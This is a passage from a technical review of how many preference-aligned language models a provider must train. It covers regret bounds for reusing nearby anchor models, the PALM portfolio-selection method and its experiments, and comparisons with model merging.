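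If $\pi_w$ is optimal at its own training weights $w$, its line touches the curve there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Its regret at $v$ is the vertical gap between the curve and the line. This gap never shrinks as the target moves away from $w$ in a fixed direction, which is the reason to prefer a near anchor. But the gap can widen faster for one anchor than for another, so the nearest anchor need not have the smallest regret.

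To bound the gap, rewrite the score at $v$ as the score at $w$ plus a correction, $J_v(\pi)=J_w(\pi)+(v-w)\cdot r(\pi)$. The regret of serving $\pi_w$ at $v$ is then

$$J_v(\pi_v)-J_v(\pi_w)=\big[J_w(\pi_v)-J_w(\pi_w)\big]+(v-w)\cdot\big(r(\pi_v)-r(\pi_w)\big)$$

The bracket can't be positive, because $\pi_w$ is the best model at $w$. Dropping it gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;(v-w)\cdot\big(r(\pi_v)-r(\pi_w)\big)$$

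The bound is small when the weights are close or the two models' rewards are similar. If the rewards change smoothly with the weights, both factors shrink in proportion to the distance between the weights, so the bound shrinks with the square of that distance. The derivation doesn't require a KL penalty and works for any set of models, as long as $\pi_v$ and $\pi_w$ are the best in that set for their respective weights.

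Evaluating this bound requires the rewards of the directly trained model, which a provider who relies on reuse doesn't have. Convexity gives another bound that needs only the anchors. If $v$ is a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from one anchor's weights $w_\ell$ to another's $w_u$, the curve at $v$ can't be higher than the straight line between its values at the anchors:

$$\mathrm{opt}(v)\le(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{opt}(w_\ell)+\lambda\,\mathrm{opt}(w_u)$$

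Subtracting the best anchor's score at $v$ from the right-hand side gives the most that best-score selection can lose there.

### How regret grows when the optima are exact

The first section showed that any model falls short of the KL-regularized optimum by $\beta$ times its divergence from that optimum. Applied to an anchor that is itself an exact optimum, this gives

$$\text{regret}=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_v)$$

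averaged over prompts. Lee and colleagues describe the closed-form policy behind this result as the unrestricted optimum. A real network can represent only some policies, so the equation is an idealization, unlike the inequality above.

For nearby weights, the divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$\text{regret}\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[(v-w)\cdot r(x,y)\big]$$

The variance is over the anchor's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. With two objectives and weights a distance $d$ apart, the formula becomes $d^2/(2\beta)$ times the variance of $r_1-r_2$. A developer can estimate that variance by sampling several responses to each prompt. If the two rewards rise and fall together by equal amounts, the variance is zero and any anchor will do. With three or more objectives, the formula suggests a better distance than the two compared earlier, because it gives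 more importance to weight changes that affect how responses are ranked.

The smallest example has one prompt and two possible responses. The first earns rewards of (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta=0.5$. Let $v$ now be the weight on the first reward. The optimal probability of the first response is

$$p_v=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2v-1}{\beta}\right)$$

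An anchor trained at 0.5 gives each response a probability of one half, the same as the reference model, so it has no KL penalty and scores 0.5 at every target. The best achievable score at target $v$ is $0.5+0.5\log\cosh(2v-1)$, so the anchor's regret is $0.5\log\cosh(2v-1)$.

| Target | First response under direct training | Regret of the 0.5 anchor | Quadratic estimate | Upper bound from the reward difference |
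|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 69% | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.161 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.217 | 0.250 | 0.381 |

A target of 1.0 is five times as far from the anchor as a target of 0.6, and its regret is about twenty-two times as large. This suggests that regret grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the spacing between anchors should cut the worst regret to roughly a quarter. For merging in the smooth quadratic example, halving the spacing cut the worst regret to about a sixteenth.

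Nearest-model selection can choose the worse model even with perfect training. With a second anchor at 1.0, a target of 0.75 is equally far from both anchors, but using the 0.5 anchor loses 0.060 and using the 1.0 anchor loses only 0.034. This is because the optimal policy changes faster around 0.5, where the responses are evenly split, than near 1.0, where the first response already dominates. Breaking the tie towards the lower weight therefore picks the worse model. Best-score selection switches to the 1.0 anchor at about 0.715 rather than 0.75.

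Convexity also bounds the regret here without training a model at the target. The curve can't rise above the straight line between its values at the two anchors, and at 0.7 that line is at 0.587. The 0.5 anchor scores 0.500 there, so its regret is at most 0.087, compared with an actual regret of 0.039.

### What breaks the smooth picture

When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy changes quickly over a narrow range of weights. In the two-response example, using an anchor trained at 0.45 for a target of 0.55 loses 0.010 when $\beta=0.5$ and 0.076 when $\beta=0.05$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the regret approaches 0.10. In that limit, the 0.45 anchor always gives the second response, so it loses nothing for targets below 0.5, but above 0.5 its regret grows in proportion to the target's distance from 0.5. An anchor trained at 0.9 is optimal for the 0.55 target, despite being much farther away,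 because it always gives the first response.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this loss a "capability tax". With weak regularization, the model concentrates on the responses that are best for its training weights, and the loss disappears only if the same responses are best for the new weights. Weak regularization is common. Kim and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their runs on mathematics problems and zero in those on HelpSteer. With a coefficient of zero, the KL divergence formula no longer applies, but the bound from the reward difference still does.

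KL-regularized training can prevent the policy from jumping as the preference weights change. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves for one such method that the policy stays continuous in the weights after any finite number of updates. The proof assumes exact updates, a policy stored as a table of probabilities, and a starting policy that is continuous in the weights and gives every action a nonzero probability. But a continuous policy can change very steeply. With $\beta=0.05$, the probability of the first response in the example rises from 12% to 88% as the weight goes from 0.45 to 0.55.

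Kim and colleagues found uneven changes in text too. They combined the outputs of two models during generation and asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With weights of (0, 1) the answer was that it is not wrong, and with (0.5, 0.5) it was nearly the same. With (0.70, 0.30) the answer was that it is generally considered wrong. A provider with models only at first weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 would use the 0.5 model for a target of 0.70 and give the opposite answer. This is a single prompt, and they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a small change in probability can change the answer.

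Rewards on different scales also distort distance. Suppose the second response in the two-response example earns 4 instead of 1. The balance point, where both responses are equally likely, moves from a weight of 0.5 to 0.8. For a target of 0.76, the anchor at 1.0 is slightly closer than the one at 0.5, but it loses 0.25, while the one at 0.5 loses only 0.17. If the developer divides the second reward by four and adjusts the weights to keep the same trade-offs, the target moves to 0.44 and the anchor at 0.5 moves to 0.2, while the other stays at 1.0, so the better anchor is now also the nearer one.

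The difference in scale can be much greater than this. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the raw helpfulness rewards ran from about −25 to 11 and the brevity rewards from 0 to 0.73, a range about fifty times smaller. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 before training. This makes the weights easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that equal steps in weight change behaviour equally.

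Training noise can hide the effect of distance altogether, since nearby anchors should differ only slightly. In Tsoi and Dönmez's study, the model trained at 0.6 beat the model trained at 0.7 on both measures, with a reward of 4.47 against 3.54 and a cost of 9.86 against 10.58. This can't happen if both models are exact optima for these two scores. Regret is never negative, so its upper bound can't be negative either, but these numbers give a bound of $0.1\times(-0.93)-0.1\times(-0.72)=-0.021$. The cause could be the mismatch between the training objective and the evaluation models, or incomplete or noisy training, but one seed per model isn't enough to tell which.

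Kim and colleagues repeated their mathematics runs with different training seeds. They placed three models at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, used the best-scoring one for each of 20 test weights, and recorded the largest relative shortfall from direct training. This shortfall ranged from 3.7% to 5.2% across seeds. Noise this large relative to the shortfall can easily make a model at a more distant weight score better than a nearer one.

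### An upper bound without smoothness and a lower bound with it

Kim and colleagues prove a transfer lemma that holds even when the policy changes abruptly. They use it to guarantee the quality of the small sets of models that their PALM algorithm selects. Suppose the anchor's weights are close to the target's for every objective separately:

$$|w_i-v_i|\le\varepsilon v_i+\delta$$

Then the anchor's score at the target satisfies

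$$J_v(\pi_w)\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}(v)-2\,(\delta R_{\max}+\varepsilon f_{\max})$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest sum of absolute average rewards that any model can earn, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the penalty. The condition allows a relative error $\varepsilon$ as well as an absolute error $\delta$ because the same absolute error matters more for a small weight. For example, using an anchor at (0.90, 0.10) for a target of (0.95, 0.05) doubles the weight on the second objective, while the same 0.05 difference between 0.50 and 0.55 changes the weight by about a tenth.

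The proof first shows that changing the weights from $v$ to $w$ alters any model's score by at most some amount $\xi$, so the model trained directly for $v$ scores at most $\xi$ lower at $w$ than at $v$. The anchor $\pi_w$ scores at least as high at $w$, since it is the best model there, and it loses at most another $\xi$ when the weights change back to $v$. Its regret at $v$ is therefore at most $2\xi$. If the anchor falls short of the optimum at $w$, a more general version of the lemma adds that shortfall to the bound.

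The lemma assumes bounded rewards and penalties and a non-negative best score. The step that uses $\varepsilon$ also assumes that every average reward is non-negative, but the standardized rewards in the HelpSteer experiments can be negative. A developer can fix this by adding a constant to each reward, which leaves the regret unchanged but loosens the bound. When $\varepsilon=0$, the sign of the rewards doesn't matter.

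Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, bound the loss from the other side. They train a small network to choose preference weights for each prompt, and they want to show that a model with fixed weights must lose something when the best weights vary. If a prompt's best weights are $v$ and the model's training weights are $w$, their bound is

$$\text{regret}\ge\frac{\mu L_r^2c^2}{2\beta^2}\,\lVert v-w\rVert^2$$

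The bound follows from three assumptions:

- The objective is strongly concave with constant $\mu$, so the score falls at least as fast as a parabola when the policy moves away from the best one.
- The weighted reward changes by at least $L_r$ times any change in the weights.
- Every response has a probability of at least $c$.

| | Kim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bound | The regret is at most this large | The regret is at least this large |
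| Growth with distance | Linear | Quadratic |
| KL penalty | Optional | Required |
| Abrupt policy changes | Allowed | Ruled out by the assumptions |
| Bound for the 0.5 anchor at target 0.6 | 0.2 | About 0.0003 |

The true regret in the last row is 0.010, so both bounds are loose. The upper bound uses $\varepsilon=0$, $\delta=0.1$ and $R_{\max}=1$. The lower bound uses $\mu=\beta$, $L_r=1$ and $c=0.12$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that any optimal policy in the example gives to a response. The upper bound is closer when regularization is very weak. In that case, serving the 0.45 anchor at 0.55 loses nearly 0.10, and the bound is still 0.2.

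Only the upper bound can show a provider that a nearby anchor is good enough, because the true loss can be much larger than a quadratic lower bound. Liu and colleagues' theorem also gives only a lower bound on the loss of their adaptive method, so it doesn't prove that the method loses less than fixed weights.

Their proof also mistakenly omits the difference between normalizing constants, which depend on the weights, when it compares the log-probabilities of two optimal policies. Suppose every response's helpfulness reward is exactly one point higher than its harmlessness reward. Changing the weights then changes the total reward, as the assumptions require, but by the same amount for every response. The optimal policy therefore stays the same and the regret is zero, even though the lower bound is positive. The proof would need to assume that changing the weights alters the differences in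 reward between responses.

Even with that repair, the lower bound would be almost zero for a language model, because it contains the square of the constant $c$, which has to be smaller than the probability of every possible response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

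## Which trade-offs should be trained so that a few models cover the rest?

Some anchors are nearly optimal over a wide range of weights, but elsewhere a small change in the weights changes which model is best. A developer would like to train few models where behaviour hardly changes and more where it changes quickly, but doesn't know in advance where those regions are. Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this problem with simulated agents before anyone studied it with language models.

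### Coverage sets and corner weights

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every setting of the preference weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes it from the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for some weights. A coverage set can be much smaller than the hull because it needs only one of two policies that tie, while the hull includes both.

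A developer could look for a coverage set by repeating ordinary single-objective training with different weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues that making this work would be a nontrivial result, and that the algorithm would in essence be multi-objective. The hard part is choosing the weights, and optimistic linear support is one method for doing so. The upper edge of the score lines from the previous section has corners where the best policy changes, and the method trains next at the corner where a new policy could improve the score most. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues combined this method with neural networks in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

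For example, suppose model A, trained with all weight on the first objective, has average rewards of (0.9, 0.7), and model B, trained with all weight on the second, has (0.5, 0.8). Ignore the KL penalty, and let $t$ be the weight on the first objective. A scores $0.7+0.2t$ and B scores $0.8-0.3t$, so both score 0.74 at $t=0.2$. By convexity, no model can score more than $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.8=0.82$ at that weight. A new model could therefore improve the score by up to 0.08 at $t=0.2$, but by at most 0.05 at $t=0.5$.

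*Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a theorem by Diederik Roijers that the largest possible improvement always occurs at a corner. With two objectives, this is because the upper bound between two trained weights is a straight line and the best current score consists of straight pieces, so the difference between them can only peak at a corner, where two pieces meet.

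A language model trained with a KL penalty usually has no finite convex coverage set, because the closed-form optimum changes whenever the weights do. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) relaxes the requirement with an ε-convex coverage set, which only has to contain a policy that scores within ε of the best for every setting of the weights.

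*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares four authors with PALM, builds such sets for a different kind of uncertainty. It assumes that one policy affects several groups of people and that nobody has agreed how to combine their rewards. It considers a family of formulas, the generalized $p$-means, that runs from the average ($p=1$) through the geometric mean ($p=0$) to the minimum ($p=-\infty$). For two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, these give 0.60, 0.52 and 0.30. The paper calls a set of policies a portfolio if it has a near-optimal member for every $p$.

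Small portfolios were enough in the three test problems, but finding them took many optimizations. For allocating aid after a natural disaster, the algorithm solved 43 optimization problems to find four policies that achieved at least 99.8% of the best value at every $p$ tested. A heuristic that solved only four problems reached 92.1%. Running many optimizations was practical because each one only had to pick the best policy from a set the researchers had already trained, whereas for a language model each one requires a training run.

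### Why evenly spaced weights can miss a model

Training on an evenly spaced grid of trade-offs can produce mostly near-identical models and still miss a useful one near the edge of the grid. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with the following invented rewards, and there is no KL penalty.

| Response | Rewards | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0.95, 0.05) | Score at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
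| X | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Y | (0.8, 8) | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Z | (0, 20) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a spacing of 0.1, the developer trains eleven models. One gives response X, ten give response Z, and none gives response Y, which is best when the second weight is between about 0.024 and 0.063. At weights (0.95, 0.05), the best of the eleven scores 1.00, which is 14% below the possible 1.16.

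As in the previous section, rescaling helps. Dividing the second reward by 20 moves the range where Y is best to weights between 0.33 and 0.57, so two points of an even grid fall inside it. Kim and colleagues rescale the rewards in all their experiments, so the case against even grids should be weaker there. But the developer can only rescale by the spread of rewards in some sample of responses or models, which may differ from the spread among the models worth serving.

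A grid could instead keep the proportional error in every weight constant, but its points would have to get closer together towards the edge, where one weight approaches zero. To cover (0.99, 0.01) within 10%, for example, it needs a point whose second weight is within 0.001 of 0.01. No finite grid of this kind can cover weights all the way down to zero.

### How PALM chooses what to train

PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs) works in three steps, each with its own tolerances:

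1. Build a grid of candidate weights that is proportional in the interior and stops getting finer near the edge.
2. Train models at a few of the candidates, and stop when every candidate provably has a good enough model.
3. Discard models until every remaining one is needed.

PALM builds the grid by treating each objective in turn as the most important, with a provisional weight of 1. The other objectives take weights from a fixed list that starts with 0 and $\alpha_0$, then increases by a factor of $1+\mu_0$ at each step, up to 1. Dividing the weights in each combination by their sum makes them add up to 1. One experiment used $\mu_0=0.4$ and $\alpha_0=0.2$, which gives the list 0, 0.20, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. With two objectives, the less important one then gets a final weight of 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43 or 0.50. Since either objective can be the less important one, and the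 equal split counts only once, there are thirteen candidates.

At this coarse setting, the grid has no candidate between 0 and 0.17, while thirteen evenly spaced weights would include one at 0.083. So despite its motivation, PALM's grid can be sparser at the edges than an evenly spaced one. A smaller $\alpha_0$ would fill the gap.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of objectives. A list of $n$ values gives $n^d-(n-1)^d$ candidates for $d$ objectives. Seven values give 13 candidates for two objectives and 1,105 for four. Sixteen values give 14,911 for four. In an earlier version of the paper, the method trained a model at every candidate before discarding any. In the current version, it trains only where it must, an approach called lazy search.

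For each candidate $v$, lazy search tracks two numbers. $L(v)$ is the highest score that any model trained so far achieves there, and $U(v)$ is an upper limit on what any model could achieve. PALM can compute $U(v)$ in three ways and uses the lowest result:

- The optimum at $v$ can exceed the optimum at trained weights $w$ by at most $R_{\max}\max_i|w_i-v_i|$, where $R_{\max}$ is again the largest possible sum of absolute average rewards.
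- If $v$ is a weighted average of several trained weights, the optimum at $v$ is at most the same average of their optima, by convexity.
- The transfer lemma says how low the score of a nearby anchor can be for a given optimum, so the anchor's score also limits the optimum.

PALM certifies a candidate when

$$L(v)\ge(1-\mu_1)\,U(v)-\alpha_1$$

If some candidates fail this test, PALM trains a model at the one that fails by the most and updates all the limits. A candidate passes once PALM has trained a model at it, so the search needs at most one run per candidate. Unlike optimistic linear support, PALM never trains at a corner weight that isn't on the grid.

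### A certificate worked through

Models A and B from above have optimal values of 0.9 and 0.8 at the two ends. Suppose the only other candidate is the midpoint, and PALM uses the convexity limit. Under that limit, no model can score more than $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85$ at the midpoint. A has rewards of (0.9, 0.7), so it scores 0.80 there.

With a tolerance of 6% and $\alpha_1=0$, a model needs a score of $0.94\times0.85=0.799$, so A passes and the search stops after two runs. With a tolerance of 5%, it needs 0.8075, so A fails and PALM trains a model at the midpoint. Suppose that model, M, has rewards of (0.86, 0.77) and scores 0.815. Then A was only 1.8% below the optimum, within the 5% tolerance, and the certificate failed because the limit of 0.85 was too high.

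The extra run is still useful in the last step, which discards models. A model covers a candidate if it scores at least $(1-\mu_2)U(v)-\alpha_2$ there, and PALM looks for the fewest models that together cover every candidate. This is the set cover problem. Solving it exactly can be slow in the worst case, so Kim and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the model covering the most uncovered candidates. With a 5% tolerance, M covers all three candidates by itself:

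| Weight on first objective | Upper limit | Score needed at 5% | A | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| 0.0 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.800 |

PALM therefore trains three models and keeps one. With the 6% tolerance, it trains only A and B and has to keep both, since neither covers the other's end of the trade-off range. A stricter search requires training more models, but the last step then has more to choose from and can produce a smaller portfolio.

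The certificate assumes that each trained model is the best possible at its own weights. If A and B each fell 3% short, the true limit at the midpoint could be $0.85/0.97=0.876$. A would then be up to 8.7% below the optimum, despite its 6% certificate. As with the transfer lemma, the training shortfall adds to the guaranteed loss, but a developer can't measure that shortfall for a language model. Mossalam and colleagues had the same problem with neural networks in 2016 and treated their upper limit as a heuristic for choosing the next run.

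### What the size theorem guarantees

The theorem limits both the loss and the number of models. The developer picks an overall $\mu$ and $\alpha$, sets each of the three proportional tolerances to $\mu/3$ and $\alpha_0$ to at most $\alpha$, and keeps $\alpha_1\le\alpha_2\le d\alpha R_{\max}$. For every setting of the weights $v$, some model in the portfolio $P$ then satisfies

$$J_v(\pi)\ge(1-2\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}(v)-\big(3d\alpha R_{\max}+2\mu f_{\max}\big)$$

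and the portfolio's size satisfies

$$|P|\le d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha\right)^{d-1}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest possible penalty, and the logarithm is natural. The formula doesn't include the number of users, but the number of objectives appears in the exponent. With $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the theorem allows about 96 models for two objectives, 6,900 for three and 444,000 for four, while the portfolios in the experiments had at most six.

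Even with 96 models, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these settings. Without a penalty, it only guarantees a score of at least $0.4\,\mathrm{opt}(v)-0.6R_{\max}$. Since $\mathrm{opt}(v)$ can't exceed $R_{\max}$, this bound is never positive, so any model with non-negative rewards meets it.

Smaller tolerances give a meaningful guarantee but may require many more models. For two rewards between 0 and 1 and no penalty, setting $\mu=0.025$ and $\alpha=0.004$ limits the loss to 5% plus 0.048, and the theorem then allows about 2,650 models. The upper bound on regret from the previous section gives nearly the same guarantee with eleven evenly spaced models. Every target is within 0.05 of one of them, and each reward can differ by at most 1, so the regret is at most $0.05\times(1+1)=0.1$.

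PALM's bound has an advantage when rewards have very different scales. As the range of one reward grows, the number of points an even grid needs to keep the same absolute loss grows roughly in proportion, while PALM's bound grows only with the logarithm of the range. For rescaled rewards, the support for PALM comes from experiments in which Kim and colleagues tuned the search and pruning tolerances separately and didn't enforce all the theorem's conditions.

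### Four experiments

Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks. The table shows what each task balances and how they obtained a model for a given setting of the weights.

| Task | Objectives | How they obtained each model | Test weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM (mathematics) | Brevity, helpfulness | Full training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | 20 |
| HelpSteer | Coherence, safety, code readability and the "Prometheus" score | LoRA training of the same model | 50 |
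| Safety Alignment | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Mixing the outputs of two 7-billion-parameter models | 100 |
| Helpful Assistants | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Mixing the outputs of three 7-billion-parameter models | 200 |

The first two tasks used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. For the other two, the researchers judged it too expensive to train a 7-billion-parameter model for every setting, so they instead used MOD, which combines the outputs of single-objective models during generation. Those two tasks therefore test PALM's choice of weights, but not how well it handles the noise of separate training runs.

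For each portfolio size, the researchers generated candidates with different tolerances and picked the best on a validation set of more than 1,000 weight settings. This took no extra training because they compared the scores with upper limits instead of true optima. For the test weights, they obtained a model at every setting and compared the portfolio's best score with that model's score. The table gives the largest relative shortfall across the test weights. Even spacing and random choice use the same number of models as PALM.

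| Task | Models kept | PALM | Even spacing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 1 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| | 2 | 2.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| HelpSteer | 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| | 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| | 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 43.4% |
| | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |
| Safety Alignment | 1 | 44.5% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 67.5% |
| | 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 61.6% |
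| | 4 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| | 4 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| | 5 | under 0.1% | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| | 6 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.3% |

HelpSteer gives the strongest evidence for PALM. It has the most objectives of the four tasks, and every model came from a real training run. With five models, the worst shortfall was 0.068 for PALM, 0.146 for even spacing and 0.413 for random choice. The difference between PALM and even spacing is larger than the variation between training seeds: over three seeds, the worst shortfall ranged from 5.5% to 8.0% for PALM and from 14.4% to 14.9% for even spacing. On the mathematics task with a single model, the two methods' ranges overlap.

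Safety Alignment with two models is the exception. The evenly spaced pair, which consists of the two single-objective models, has a worst relative shortfall of 5.3%, against 5.4% for PALM. In absolute terms, its worst loss is clearly smaller, at 0.029 against 0.053. PALM's average relative shortfall is smaller (0.2% against 0.4%), but both are tiny.

Users may not get good compromises even though the two extreme models do so well. The task scores responses with the Beaver reward and cost models, which Tsoi and Dönmez also used. In their results, best-score selection sent almost every user to an extreme model. If the achievable front is nearly flat, a weighted sum hardly distinguishes a moderate model from an extreme one, and a portfolio can have a small shortfall without containing any moderate models.

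The 13.7% shortfall for even spacing on Helpful Assistants overstates the method's weakness. With three objectives, an even grid can have three, six or ten points, but not five, so the five-model test used five points drawn at random from the six-point grid. With all six points, the shortfall was 1.0%, so most of PALM's lead at five models comes from the missing point.

### What a percentage means

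The percentages are hard to compare across tasks because each one depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose all the weight is on helpfulness, and on the mathematics task direct training gives an average raw helpfulness of 5 while the reused model gives 3. If the scale is set so that −25.38 becomes 0 and 11.06 becomes 1, the scores are 0.834 and 0.779, a shortfall of 6.6%. If zero were instead the base model's average, say 2, the improvements would be 3 and 1, a shortfall of 67%, even though the regret in raw reward would still be 2.

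On HelpSteer, a reward of zero does lie near the base model's average, because the researchers subtracted the average reward of 2,000 base-model responses and divided by the standard deviation. A 6.8% shortfall therefore means losing roughly that share of the improvement from direct training, which is a stricter test than the 2.5% on the mathematics task.

The benchmark consists of models obtained in the same way as the portfolio's, so a weakness that they all share also doesn't show up in the shortfall. In the two mixing tasks, a shortfall of almost zero means that the portfolio nearly matches MOD at the target, but it doesn't show how the portfolio compares with direct training.

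### How much comes from the extra training runs

PALM trains more models than it keeps. For the five-model HelpSteer portfolios, lazy search trained 11 or 12 of the 14,911 candidates on the grid, depending on the seed, while even spacing needs only five. Most of the mathematics portfolios came from the strictest version of lazy search, which required an exact certificate. It trained between 6 and 13 models on a grid of 13, so it sometimes saved no training.

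The researchers also tried five grids of different sizes on HelpSteer before choosing the final portfolios. For the first training seed, those searches used 6, 7, 9, 9 and 11 runs, or 42 in total if they shared no models. A developer who already knew good tolerances would need only one search.

An ablation replaced PALM's grid with an even one of the same size but kept the search and pruning. On HelpSteer, this variant trained between 10 and 12 models and kept five, with a worst shortfall of 9.7%. Search and pruning on an even grid therefore account for 4.9 of the 7.9 percentage points that PALM gains over plain even spacing, and PALM's own grid accounts for the other 3.0.

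| Task and number of models | PALM | Even grid with PALM's search and pruning |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM, 2 | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| RLVR-GSM, 3 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| HelpSteer, 4 | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| HelpSteer, 5 | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Safety Alignment, 3 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Helpful Assistants, 3 | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Helpful Assistants, 4 | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The mathematics rows compare the methods on the same two training seeds, so PALM's figures differ slightly from the five-seed averages above. PALM's grid helps in most rows and makes no visible difference on Safety Alignment. The gain on the mathematics task can't come from finer coverage of the edges, because PALM's grid for that task has no candidates between 0 and 0.17. With only two seeds, part of the gain could also be luck.

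Two other variants used clustering, apparently to choose which models to keep. With five models on HelpSteer, the worst shortfall was 13.8% for k-center clustering and 16.1% for k-means, about as bad as even spacing. Clustering can group models that look similar without testing whether each target still has a model that scores well.

Each training run might take less compute. PALM starts every run from the same base model, whereas Mossalam and colleagues started each one from the network trained at the nearest preference weights. In a simulated treasure hunt, their method gave more accurate results than starting from scratch, especially when they reset the last layer. Nobody has reported whether it would help PALM.

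### Many rewards, few of which matter

For the nineteen rewards that the HelpSteer reward model produces, the theorem's limit is more than $10^{31}$ models at $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, which is too high to be useful. Kim and colleagues suggest a way to lower it, based on the fact that most users care about only a few qualities. If every user puts weight on at most $S$ of the $d$ rewards, a developer can run PALM separately on each group of $S$ rewards and combine the portfolios. With $S=2$, there are 171 pairs of rewards, and the limit drops to about 16,400 models. That is still far too many to train, though known patterns in users' preferences could rule out most pairs.

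Rewards that rise and fall together offer a better way to train fewer models, because a model trained for one also serves the others. To pick the four HelpSteer objectives, the researchers sampled 2,000 responses from the base model. After excluding verbosity and complexity, they searched all 2,380 groups of four among the remaining seventeen rewards for the group with the least overlap. They then tested the same portfolios, trained only on those four rewards, on targets spread over all nineteen.

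The worst shortfall was 20.6% for two PALM models and 16.7% for three, compared with 17.6% and 14.2% on the original four rewards. The fifteen other rewards added only about three percentage points to the worst shortfall. Random portfolios of two and three models fell short by 67.4% and 52.5%.

However, the test contained few users with unusual priorities. Half of its 100 targets put all their weight on the four training rewards. Another 40 came from a distribution that spreads weight over all nineteen rewards, about 5% each on average, so they tend to resemble one another. Only the remaining ten came from a distribution that favours a few rewards. Because no model was trained for verbosity, a user who cares mostly about it could fare much worse than these figures suggest.

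### Choosing anchors for selection or for merging

All of PALM's results use best-score selection. A provider who instead served the model with the nearest training weights would lose the guarantee, because PALM keeps models for their scores and may discard the one nearest to a target. In the worked example, if a provider kept A and B under the 6% tolerance, nearest-weight selection would choose B for a target with a weight of 0.4 on the first objective, even though B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.78.

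Kim and colleagues don't compare PALM with merging either. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of training runs. The 11 or 12 models from a HelpSteer search could all serve as anchors, and merging them would produce many more models without further training. It might then be better to keep some of the models PALM discards. Selection benefits from models that behave differently, since each can serve its own range of targets, but merging is most accurate between anchors close together. A good portfolio for selection may therefore be a poor set of anchors for merging. Xie and colleagues choose training rewards specifically for models they intend to merge.

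## Does merging match one model per trade-off in experiments?

Merging can fall short in two ways. Sometimes no choice of merging coefficients gives a model as good as direct training would, so merging doesn't reach the Pareto front. Other times good merges exist, but the merge made for a requested preference weight gives a different trade-off from the one requested. The second problem is easier to fix, because a provider can try other coefficients without any more training. Many experiments report only hypervolume, which doesn't measure whether each merge matches its requested weight.

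### The 2023 tests of rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues ran their text experiments on an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, using LoRA adapters and PPO. For two summarization tasks, they also trained models directly at a range of mixed weights. The table gives the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Merging | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
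| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Merging was 8% worse than direct training on news and 1% better on Reddit. These percentages depend on where the ideal point lies, but the fronts from merging and direct training also had similar shapes. For these two tasks, merging two anchor models came close to matching the whole set of directly trained models.

There is less evidence for the other text tasks. For Stack Exchange answers, film reviews and an assistant with two rewards, the only directly trained model weighted the rewards equally. The merged front passed through its scores, which supports merging at that balance but leaves the others untested. For an assistant with four rewards, the only merge tested was the equal average of the four anchors.

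The rewards in those tasks were also unlikely to conflict, because all the reward models scored answers on adequacy and differed mainly in architecture and training procedure. Merging should be easiest when training on the different rewards moves the anchors in similar directions.

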